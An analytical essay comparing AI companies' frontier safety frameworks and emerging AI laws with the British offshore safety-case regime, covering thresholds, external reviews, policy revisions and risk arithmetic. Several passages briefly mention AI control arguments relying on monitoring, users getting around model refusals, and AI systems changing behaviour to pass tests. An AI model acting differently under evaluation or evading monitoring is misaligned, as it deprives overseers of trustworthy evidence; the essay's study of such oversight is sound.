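Suppose a new model raises an untrained person's chance of producing a dangerous pathogen from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. That is ten times higher, but 99 attempts in 100 still fail. Two companies could reasonably disagree about whether the help is "significant" or "meaningful", and an outsider couldn't tell from either word which company is right.

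Google DeepMind's reference to expected harm comes closest to the offshore measures. If ten people a year made an attempt, the model would add

$$10 \times \left(\frac{1}{100} - \frac{1}{1{,}000}\right) = 0.09$$

successful attempts per year, or about one every 11 years. Multiplied by the deaths from each attack, this would give a figure much like an installation's potential loss of life. But the framework does not state how much added harm is too much, and nobody knows how many people would try.

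### Who decides

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member who oversees the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to do next. They need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company, only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers already create. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. Google DeepMind also leaves the decision to internal bodies.

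Outsiders can object, but they cannot stop a release under any of the three frameworks. Anthropic has the most detailed arrangements for hearing objections. It must get an external review when a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the research threshold and the public version omits information readers would need to judge its conclusions. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they may publish their disagreements. The trust approves the choice of reviewers and can request a review at other times.

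Anthropic also commissions a yearly third-party check of whether it followed its own procedures. The check does not cover whether the resulting decisions were safe.

### Agreement on the outline

The frameworks are more alike in structure than in the limits they set. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared the policies of 12 companies. All 12 covered accountability and how the company would update its policy. Nine specified how often the company would test its models, eight included conditions for halting development, and seven described efforts to draw out a model's full abilities during tests.

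The four without such conditions were Naver, Cohere, Amazon and xAI. All four had signed the Seoul commitments, which included a promise not to develop a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. Their frameworks might still have restricted deployment, but they were weaker on development than the companies had promised.

Imitation probably explains much of the similarity. Anthropic wanted its policy to be an example for other companies, and the Seoul commitments gave signatories a common outline. Governments then turned that outline into rules. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found signs of an emerging consensus on regulating the most capable models through published safety frameworks.

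Companies differ on which dangers to include. OpenAI has thresholds for cyberattacks, but none of Anthropic's four thresholds covers them. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in April 2025. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework.

OpenAI seems to have returned to the subject of harmful manipulation because of the law. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document that explains how its practices meet Californian and European requirements. The document's contents include "harmful manipulation", which the European code of practice lists among the risks that every signatory must assess.

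### Reviewers who disagreed

METR has twice challenged Anthropic's assessment of the risks from automated research. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that the report did not adequately support the company's claim that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research was very low. Anthropic then planned changes to the report, and METR (2026) published an updated review that accounted for them.

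HSE's objections to the first offshore safety cases also mostly improved the paperwork. A better safety argument is useful, but it does not change the AI model it describes.

The second challenge concerned whether Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August report and extensive other non-public data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models as of 15 July was low, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the threshold already. Anthropic could remove non-public information from the review, although METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so.

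Five days later Anthropic announced that it had met its research threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traced the change through the prospectus for the company's planned share sale. An earlier version said Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold. The amendment of 10 November said it had met it, based on expected progress rather than observations of current models. A document from the day before said that the company's newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the threshold, though the company was uncertain.

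Zinner pointed out that both statements can be true, because one describes a model and the other a rate of progress. The difference matters because external review is compulsory for reports that cover a model Anthropic judges to have crossed the threshold. If Anthropic decides that its research has crossed the threshold but none of its individual models has, it could argue that it does not yet need an external review.

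METR's review of the August report was therefore probably more than the policy required. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust could request an external review of that report but had not done so. According to its contents list, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also includes a review by Claude of one of the report's risk assessments. Anthropic's own model is hardly an independent reviewer, though it may well find errors.

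OpenAI has also reported that a model might have crossed one of its thresholds. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, it announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released, having reached this conclusion the night before. This is good evidence that a threshold a company sets for itself can produce a result the company finds inconvenient. The framework then required OpenAI to have adequate safeguards during the model's development, but OpenAI also decided what was adequate.

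Government officials have challenged companies' models more than their criteria. In July 2026 the White House was close to finishing a voluntary system for reviewing advanced models before release. In *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, Hess (2026) reported that it was unclear how the reviews would work, which models they would cover and whether companies could really decline. By December, in *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) described a bill requiring approval before release as effectively a formal version of what the administration was already doing. No court appears to have ruled on whether a developer's threshold was strict enough.

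### What successive versions changed

Anthropic makes drift unusually easy to study because it publishes every version of its policy with a list of changes. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept risks "below acceptable levels". In the most important change, version 3.0, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), ended that commitment in February 2026. The company now promises to delay only in certain competitive situations, though it remains free to pause at any time.

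The table shows some smaller changes, with the reasons Anthropic gave for them.

| Subject | Earlier rule | Later rule | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model able to copy itself and survive on its own | Triggers stronger safeguards | Triggers more testing (2024) | The abilities it first had in mind did not justify the safeguards |
| Full testing | Every three months | After six months of improvements or a fourfold increase in effective computing power (2024) | Frequent deadlines led to rushed tests |
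| Margin between tests and the danger level | Sixfold | Informal forecasts (2024) | The science was too immature for a precise margin |
| Tests for the next safety level | Define them before reaching the present level | No such commitment (March 2025) | Thresholds do not fall into neat levels |
| Theft of a model by sophisticated insiders | Security standard excludes only some state-backed insiders | Excludes all sophisticated insiders (May 2025) | The main threats do not depend on such theft |

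Each reason is plausible on its own, but four of the five changes relaxed or removed a requirement, and the other replaced an automatic consequence with further investigation. The timing of the last change is also uncomfortable, because Anthropic narrowed its security standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard.

Anthropic (2026) also disclosed some lapses from the policy's first year. It had finished one set of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It concluded, among other things, that the policy needed more flexibility, and its response included doubling the testing interval.

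Anthropic's research threshold has changed repeatedly within a few months. In February 2026 it referred to compressing two years of AI progress from the period 2018–2024 into one. This could mean either twice as much progress or twice as much output from each researcher, so in April Anthropic specified progress. In July it decided that the threshold would not be met if AI only made up for a slowdown in other sources of improvement. For example, effective computing power might have been growing ninefold a year, but would now grow only threefold without AI's help because other sources of improvement ran out. If AI kept growth at ninefold, progress would be twice as fast as it would be without AI, since ninefold growth equals two successive threefold increases, but no faster than before.

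Anthropic reasoned that the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration, and a steady rate is not runaway acceleration. A critic could say that Anthropic changed the calculation in a way that lets the same model pass. However, Anthropic declared the threshold met four months later even under the July wording, so the change did not protect it from an unwelcome result for long.

Changes at OpenAI are harder to interpret because its old grade described the risk after safeguards, while the new one describes a model's ability before them. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium" risk but would now consider releasing "high-risk" models with appropriate precautions. The new limit may not be much looser, since a model with dangerous knowledge and excellent filters could have been medium under the old system and High under the new one,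 and OpenAI could release it under both.

The more serious question is how good the filters must be. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised "stronger requirements" for what counts as sufficiently reducing a risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from the same year, found the new structure more sensible but objected that the safeguards sections generally gave no level of assurance. OpenAI could therefore accept weaker evidence without changing the framework's wording.

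According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the latest revision, the company now tracks some risks earlier and has raised its security standard for misuse risks, adding measures against insiders and well-funded criminal groups or other non-state attackers. Anthropic had excluded sophisticated insiders from its own standard 11 months earlier. A developer can tighten the limits it sets for itself even when a competitor has loosened its own.

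A company's practice can also depart from what it has said about its safeguards. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security specialist's reading of the company's own report covering February to July, Anthropic disclosed an 11-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed earlier. It raised its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as a result. The gap is much like the seized refuge dampers offshore, except that the company found and published the fault itself. Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research had also stopped being useful, because models now scored near the top of them.

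### When competitors do less

All three developers have written terms that make their safeguards depend on what other companies do. None of the offshore criteria described so far depends on what other operators do, so an operator cannot excuse a leaking refuge by showing that another platform has a worse one.

Anthropic's first policy allowed substantial loosening only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state recklessly building dangerous AI. By version 2.2, a footnote also allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer, even an ordinary competitor, passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. To do so, Anthropic had to acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to act. Version 3.0 went further by separating the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry.

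The current policy instead describes when competition would require Anthropic to be *more* careful. If Anthropic has a model past the research threshold and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match their overall level of protection or delay until it does. Neither promise applies in the most likely situation, a close race in which some competitors are careless.

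OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the situation has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Under the second version of Google DeepMind's framework (2025), the company's adoption of its protocols could depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

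Anthropic explained its change as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that if a careful developer pauses and others do not, the least careful developers set the pace of development, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. The company acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

A hypothetical example shows both the strength of this argument and its danger. Six companies each have a model that could help terrorists. The first to release without safeguards creates a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a catastrophe. Each later release adds only 1 in 10,000, because a terrorist can already use the first model. If all six release,

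$$\frac{1}{1{,}000} + 5 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} = \frac{1.5}{1{,}000}$$

If one company restores its safeguards, the total risk falls only to 1.4 in 1,000, so acting alone achieves little. But five of the six companies can each truthfully call their own contribution small, though together they have raised the total by 50%. This risk would not exist if all six had kept their safeguards. The argument therefore supports a rule that binds every company much better than it supports each company relaxing its own safeguards.

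Anthropic similarly wants third parties to decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and which arguments are adequate. But it still sometimes acts alone. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November 2026 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up.

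### Laws that receive criteria and bills that would replace them

Laws in Europe and the United States now require developers to write safety criteria, but no law in force requires a public body to accept them before a developer releases a model. Carnegie Endowment (2025) described how American states had moved away from liability and towards requiring transparency, partly because of controversy over an earlier Californian bill.

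| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Who receives the developer's criteria | Must anyone approve before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Voluntary way of complying with a binding law | European AI Office | No |
| California's SB 53 | In force | The public | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | The public and a state office | No |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Bill | A new federal regulator | No, but the government could block a dangerous model |
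| MONITOR Act | Bill | A new federal regulator | Yes, the model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | A new federal regulator | The model must meet government standards |

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is the closest of these to the offshore system. It helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act. A signatory must write "systemic risk acceptance criteria" and explain why they are appropriate. It must not proceed with a model whose risks it finds unacceptable. It sends its framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, but does not need the office to accept either document before releasing the model. Since August 2026, however, the European Commission has been able to demand information, test models, order further safeguards and, in serious cases, have a model withdrawn from the market. Signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI and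 Google, but Meta refused to sign.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a framework explaining the thresholds they use to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The law sets no threshold itself, but developers must follow the frameworks they publish, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. California is still deciding how to implement much of this, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argued that its choices would affect AI governance well beyond the state.

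Strict penalties for breaking a promise may encourage companies to promise less. Anthropic and OpenAI keep separate documents for their legal duties, so the attorney general may be unable to enforce commitments that appear only in their voluntary policies.

The law and the companies also mean different things by catastrophe. SB 53 covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. An attack that killed 100 people would count under the law but fall far short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" in its ordinary sense, for dangers such as threats to human existence, and addresses the legal definition elsewhere.

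The RAISE Act closely follows SB 53. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, from the technology policy group FPF, compared both state laws with an earlier federal draft and found that only the state laws required the harm to come from a single incident. A model that helped with twenty separate attacks, each killing ten people, might therefore count under the draft but not under either state law.

That draft led to the first version of the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte announced in July in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supported it, this version would have let the government suspend a model's development or deployment and would have overridden new state laws on auditing, incident reports and risk disclosure. Representative Lori Trahan's later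 revision does not override stronger state laws, and Obernolte has not formally joined it.

Hashim and colleagues write that each of the three current proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with some power to block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would rely on independent organisations to check the models, and the FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before any use, including internal use. The government would write the safety standards, so developers' own thresholds would no longer determine what was safe enough. The government could also limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of these measures would start only after 18 months, but the commerce secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt.

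Amodei has asked for legislation with several of the same elements. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and control over the pace of the most advanced AI. Anthropic had already begun working with such evaluators voluntarily.

For now, federal policy relies mainly on promises. In September 2026 six companies signed an accord with the White House on independent audits and internal controls. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, described it as self-regulation, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies and the administration agreed the first deadlines on 3 December,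 though the accord remains nonbinding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX must hire external safety auditors by 31 December. The deadlines for control standards and board reviews fall in January, so the companies may choose auditors before settling the standards.

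## Which offshore conditions hold for AI

British offshore companies set their own risk limits inside a larger system of inspectors, safety representatives and legal duties. American officials considered adopting such a system after the *Deepwater Horizon* explosion. In *Explaining "Safety Case"* (2012), Andrew Hopkins, an emeritus professor at the Australian National University, set out for them five features that he argued a working regime must have.

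| Feature | British offshore regime | AI developers, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Framework for managing hazards | Must cover every major accident hazard | Published frameworks, mostly covering hazards the developer selects |
| Duty to make the case to a regulator | HSE must accept the case before operation | Some developers send documents to the EU's AI Office, but nobody has to accept them before release |
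| Competent, independent regulator | HSE, with inspectors who go aboard | The European Commission can test models and order safeguards; American proposals for a regulator are still bills |
| Workforce involvement | Companies must consult safety representatives | The people most at risk are the public, who seldom take part |
| General duty of care | Reduce risk as low as reasonably practicable | A European duty to manage serious risks; California mainly holds developers to their own frameworks |

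Hopkins thought that American oil regulation already had a framework for managing hazards and some employee participation by 2012, but that it didn't amount to a safety case regime.

### Hazards and the arguments about them

Offshore engineers often look for hazards by stating what each part of a plant should do, then asking what would happen if it deviated, for example with "no" flow or "more" pressure. A general-purpose AI model has no comparable statement of normal operation, because its users decide what to do with it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. Developers' frameworks concentrate on what a model can do, and pay less attention to how people get access to it and what other software it can use.

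Researchers have proposed safety cases for individual AI models, to supplement these company-wide frameworks. In one of the first proposals, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, sorted the possible arguments into four kinds:

- **Inability:** the model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting.
- **Control:** the model might be able to, but monitoring and other measures would stop it.
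- **Trustworthiness:** the model could cause a catastrophe, but it reliably behaves as its developer intends.
- **Deference:** AI advisers at least as credible as human experts judge that the model is safe.

Clymer and colleagues describe four kinds of argument that an AI system is safe: inability, control, trustworthiness and deference. An inability argument is like showing that a platform holds too little gas to threaten its refuge, and a control argument is like relying on the refuge's walls. The other two have no offshore counterpart. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move from the first kind towards the last as models became more capable, so offshore experience will probably help least with the most capable models.

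To make an inability argument, testers think of ways to cause a catastrophe, design tasks that anyone attempting them would have to complete, and show that the model fails those tasks even after extra training. The argument covers only the ways testers think of, and it no longer holds once models start passing the tasks. OpenAI's Astra reached that point for cyberattacks in August 2026.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gave the best reasons for thinking that the offshore approach suits AI. Nobody knows exactly which rules would make an advanced model safe, and any rules would soon be out of date. Developers know far more about their models than regulators do, and only a few well-funded companies build the most advanced ones. The small number of developers is an advantage over the North Sea, where HSE received 216 safety cases in six months. However, not knowing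 what would make a model safe also makes a safety case hard to judge, and Buhl and colleagues expected reviews of AI cases to be more subjective than usual.

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) support safety cases for AI but object to how researchers have adapted them. Aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, not merely because the aircraft don't crash in tests. Most AI safety cases start from a finished model and rely on tests having found nothing wrong with it.

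This is a fair criticism, but Britain's first offshore safety cases also came late. They covered installations that were already operating, and companies still found a great deal to fix. Late fixes are less dependable for AI, however. An operator that puts its living quarters at the end of a 70-metre bridge can be confident that the crew is further from the gas, but a developer that trains a finished model to refuse dangerous requests can be less sure that the training will work. Buhl and colleagues noted that users had easily got around such refusals.

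### Who checks the case

Hopkins warned that many governments had passed safety case laws without creating a regulator able to judge the cases. His example was the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that crashed in Afghanistan in 2006. The air force had prepared and approved the safety case itself, with no outside regulator to challenge it, and the case did not identify the hazards behind the crash. The official review called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, cited the same review in her testimony to the US Senate, *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* (2011). She warned of a "paperwork culture" in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but do little to make it safe.

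AI developers' decisions to release models resemble the air force's approval of the Nimrod safety case more than HSE's acceptance, because the organisation that writes the argument also decides whether it is good enough. Unlike the Nimrod case, AI releases have outside reviewers, such as METR, who can publish objections. But Ziosi and colleagues describe research on early AI audits in which the developer chose and paid the auditor, set the scope and could sometimes block publication. Auditors who can see only a model's answers also miss risks that they might find with access to its inner workings.

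Leveson doubted that most governments could afford to review safety cases properly. In a mailing-list discussion, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), she wrote that Britain had about as many offshore inspectors as rigs and Norway had about 100 staff checking 105 installations. The United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500 installations, or one for every 58.

An AI regulator should need fewer reviewers than an offshore regulator. If ten companies build the most advanced models, an agency with 100 reviewers would have ten for each. Finding those reviewers would be difficult, however. Hopkins thought regulators had to be able to talk to company risk managers as equals, and Buhl and colleagues expected that an AI regulator would need to pay unusually high salaries to attract people who could do this.

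### Knowledge, exposure and the duty of care

Offshore workers had two claims to a say in the safety case. Wilkinson pointed out that they know what really happens on the installation and that they suffer if safety fails. In AI, a developer's engineers know how it trained and tested a model, but the public bears nearly all the risk of a catastrophe and knows little about it. Consulting staff could therefore improve a developer's safety case, but it could not show that the people at risk accept its risk limits. Researchers have suggested panels that include the public, though Ziosi and colleagues found that methods for involving affected people remain limited or underused.

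The contrast with offshore is only partial. Paterson (2011) observed that the Gulf of Mexico spill made offshore regulation a concern for many more people than those on board. But the numerical limits British companies agreed on were for workers.

A general duty of care lets a regulator demand a precaution that no specific rule mentions. Hopkins contrasted Britain's duty with the American one, which covers recognised hazards that are causing or are "likely to cause death or serious physical harm". A refinery with several safety barriers can lose one and still be unlikely to have a disaster, so the American duty is very hard to enforce against disaster risks, where it matters most. After the Texas City refinery disaster, BP resisted a performance standard for its existing relief valves, partly by arguing that it was only a recommended practice.

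An AI developer that removed one of several filters could argue that a catastrophe was still unlikely, and might also argue that no rule required that filter. The EU's AI Act is closer to the British duty because it calls for measures proportionate to the severity and probability of the risk.

Copying the British duty would probably achieve less for AI, at least at first. Critics objected that safety cases let employers choose their own risk criteria. Hopkins replied that this is not a problem where "reasonably practicable" has come to mean following good industry practice. That answer relies on decades of agreed standards for things like relief valves and fire walls. Feakins and colleagues note that AI has no equivalent standards yet. A court deciding whether a developer had done everything reasonably practicable would have little to compare the developer with except other developers.

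### Frequencies without records

Offshore analysts could check part of their arithmetic against experience. A hundred platforms operating for ten years provide 1,000 platform-years of records. If a type of fire occurs once in 500 platform-years, those records should contain about two, and an analyst who had estimated once in 50,000 would have to explain the discrepancy. Nobody had similar records of refuges failing in fires, but there were records of the leaks and equipment failures used to estimate how often refuges would fail.

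*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) explains why risk is harder to estimate for AI than for offshore installations. There are few past incidents, so most estimates have to come from risk models and expert judgement. Companies know what their AI models can do, while governments hold the intelligence about who might misuse them.

One remedy they discuss is to divide a biological attack into five steps, from the idea to the release, and ask different experts about each. Suppose the experts give a group of attackers a 20% chance of completing each step if it has completed the ones before. The chance of completing all five is

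$$0.2^5 = 0.00032 \approx \frac{1}{3{,}100}$$

If the true chance at each step is 40%, the result is about 1 in 98, or 32 times higher. Errors in opposite directions would partly cancel, but experts who rely on the same few studies may all be wrong in the same direction. A clear advantage of the method is that an expert who sees only one step doesn't know whether the total will pass, so can't easily adjust the answer to make it pass.

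Cyberattacks may be the exception, because they happen constantly and leave evidence. Ziosi and colleagues describe a method that starts from the risk without AI, divides an attack into steps and estimates what AI adds to each. Researchers have applied it to nine cyber risk models. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) argues that thresholds of this kind could become measurable and testable, but acknowledges that no criteria for intolerable risk are widely agreed.

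Tests of AI models are also harder to interpret than tests of equipment. A seized damper stays open whether or not an inspector is watching, but Buhl and colleagues warned that AI systems may change their behaviour to pass a test. A good result would then not show how the system behaves in use.

### For and against a number

Koessler and colleagues contrast the capability thresholds in developers' frameworks with risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood and severity of harm. They argue that a company that sets a risk threshold in advance cannot decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. They add that the company can use the same units for biological and cyber risks, and so avoid guarding heavily against one while neglecting the other, and that it remains free to choose its safeguards.

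However, estimates of AI risk are unreliable, and a risk limit gives the company a reason to produce low ones. DNV had warned of the same incentive offshore. Setting a limit also requires deciding how to weigh benefits against deaths. Koessler and colleagues answer that companies already make that decision whenever they release a model, but without stating what risk they have accepted. They recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help choose capability thresholds, and not basing decisions automatically on either until estimates improve. They think regulators have the most legitimacy to set the limits.

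Developers have mostly adopted the capability thresholds without the risk thresholds behind them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored a framework that defines severe harm exactly as OpenAI's does at 10% for quantified risk tolerance. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) found that phrases such as "meaningful uplift" still lacked the quantitative definitions needed to enforce them consistently.

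AI is also far from having a common benchmark, as the example figures in the research show. Clymer and colleagues give a 0.1% chance of catastrophe over the period a system is in use as an example of acceptable risk. Buhl and colleagues give a 1 in 10 million yearly chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people as an example of unacceptable risk. For a system in use for one year, the first figure is 10,000 times the second. Neither paper proposed its figure as a standard, but a developer looking for a precedent could cite either.

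Experience could never confirm that developers were meeting the stricter figure. If 1,000 systems each ran for ten years at exactly that level of risk, the expected number of such events would be

$$1{,}000 \times 10 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000{,}000} = \frac{1}{1{,}000}$$

A clean record over those ten years would therefore be almost as likely if the true risk were ten times higher.

### When everyone is exposed

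The offshore limits on individual risk do not transfer to a danger that everyone shares. HSE's upper limit on a member of the public's risk of death is 1 in 10,000 a year. This works for a nuclear plant because only a few people live close enough to face a risk near the limit. If all eight billion people faced that risk, 800,000 would die each year. Even 1 in a million, which HSE treats as broadly acceptable, would mean 8,000 deaths a year.

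AI therefore needs limits on events that kill many people, which are the kind of limits offshore companies agreed on least. HSE's one published figure, from Canvey Island, was 1 in 5,000 a year for an accident that kills 50 or more. If the limit became stricter in proportion to the number of deaths, it would be 1 in 100,000 a year for 1,000 deaths. The example from Buhl and colleagues is 100 times stricter than that, though it applies to one AI system, while HSE's figure applies to one industrial site.

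The damage from the worst accident on a platform is also limited. Even Piper Alpha destroyed only one installation, and other companies could learn from the disaster before a similar one happened to them. Clymer and colleagues point out that an AI developer may run millions of copies of the same model, so a dangerous flaw in one copy is probably in all of them. They recommend accepting only lower probabilities for worse outcomes, as aviation does.

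That rule is impractical for the worst outcomes. An event with a yearly chance of 1 in 10 million that kills 1,000 people causes an average of one death every 10,000 years. A catastrophe that killed all eight billion people would have the same average if it happened only once in 80 trillion years, and nobody could demonstrate a rate that low.

Feakins and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest that the ALARP principle eases it, because it gives a developer a point at which to stop adding safeguards. But the ALARP calculation also requires a finite loss. If human extinction counts as an infinite loss, any safeguard that makes it even slightly less likely would justify any expense, and the developer could never stop. Somebody would have to put a finite value on the worst outcome or decide on other grounds when the safeguards were sufficient.

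### A case that goes out of date

A British safety case can go up to five years between full reviews. In Buhl and colleagues' sample AI case, the developer allows for a year of expected improvements in how people use the model, and for some further training. Once the model exceeds those allowances, the developer needs a new case. Someone may also discover a way around the model's safeguards the day after release. A developer that has published the model for anyone to download cannot recall the copies, whereas the authorities can shut down an offshore platform.

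Rapid replacement also makes possible a kind of drift that a fixed offshore limit would catch. Ziosi and colleagues report that many developers judge a model by the risk it adds to some baseline, which may be the company's previous model or a competitor's. Suppose that each new model raises the risk by 10% over the last one, and the developer considers 10% acceptable. After ten models the risk has grown by a factor of

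$$1.1^{10} \approx 2.6$$

and every model has passed. An offshore operator that compared each year's IRPA with the previous year's could do the same, but its figure would eventually reach 1 in 1,000.

### Leveson's objection and the replies

Leveson's best-known objection to safety cases is that they invite confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence for what one already believes. A team whose job is to argue that a system is safe will tend to find reasons to think so, and she argued that reviewers have the same bias. Hobbs (2015) went further in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reporting research indicating that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a safety case free of this bias.

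Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who support safety cases, accepted the risk of confirmation bias as a credible criticism. They rejected other criticisms that rested on false premises, such as that companies only write the case at the end of development. Habli and other researchers later found that AI safety cases concentrate on justifying a finished model, so the criticism about timing may be fair for AI even though it was unfair to established industries.

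The strongest reply to Leveson came from Wilkinson, who had helped develop the offshore regime at HSE. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, he argued that Britain and Australia emphasise rigorous challenge by the regulator so heavily precisely because of confirmation bias. This is a good answer for the North Sea, where HSE sent companies nearly three serious objections per safety case. It doesn't work for AI until a regulator has the expertise to raise such objections and the power to make companies address them.

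Even a powerful regulator may struggle to regulate a system it does not understand. Leveson described a European official who accepted probability calculations because the systems in his industry had become too complex for regulators to understand. She asked how he could tell whether the calculations were reasonable, and he had no answer. AI regulators would find her question harder still, because developers themselves do not fully understand how their models work.

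Clymer and colleagues suggest another remedy, which is to have a second team write a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous, so that reviewers hear both sides, as in a trial. Feakins and colleagues object that British defence authorities considered risk cases and rejected them. That rejection shows that risk cases are not established safety practice, but it does not show that they would fail for AI. The second team could at least look for evidence that the team writing the safety case had no reason to seek.

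Leveson preferred detailed rules based on past experience, as in civil aviation and the US Navy's submarine safety programme. Wilkinson replied that one navy with a few classes of submarine is very different from dozens of companies with platforms that are nearly all unique. AI also lacks the past experience that such rules need, so Leveson's criticism applies to AI better than her alternative does. Buhl and colleagues propose a compromise, in which regulators use safety cases for the newest models and gradually turn the practices that work into rules for later models of similar ability.

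Leveson also asked whether safety cases work. She had written that offshore oil, among other industries, had much higher accident rates after adopting them. Wilkinson objected that she gave no source and that North Sea data did not support the claim. Better evidence is hard to find because major accidents are rare. Hopkins cited a 2006 study, done for HSE, of the similar regime for onshore sites. It found no direct evidence that that regime reduced the risk of major accidents, and none had been expected.

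Wilkinson pointed to a 2003 review for HSE, which found good support for the claim that the offshore regulations improved the identification and control of hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations so systematically before. This benefit could carry over to AI even without accident records or an agreed numerical limit on risk, as long as the developer really looks for hazards, which the air force did not do when it examined the Nimrod aircraft.
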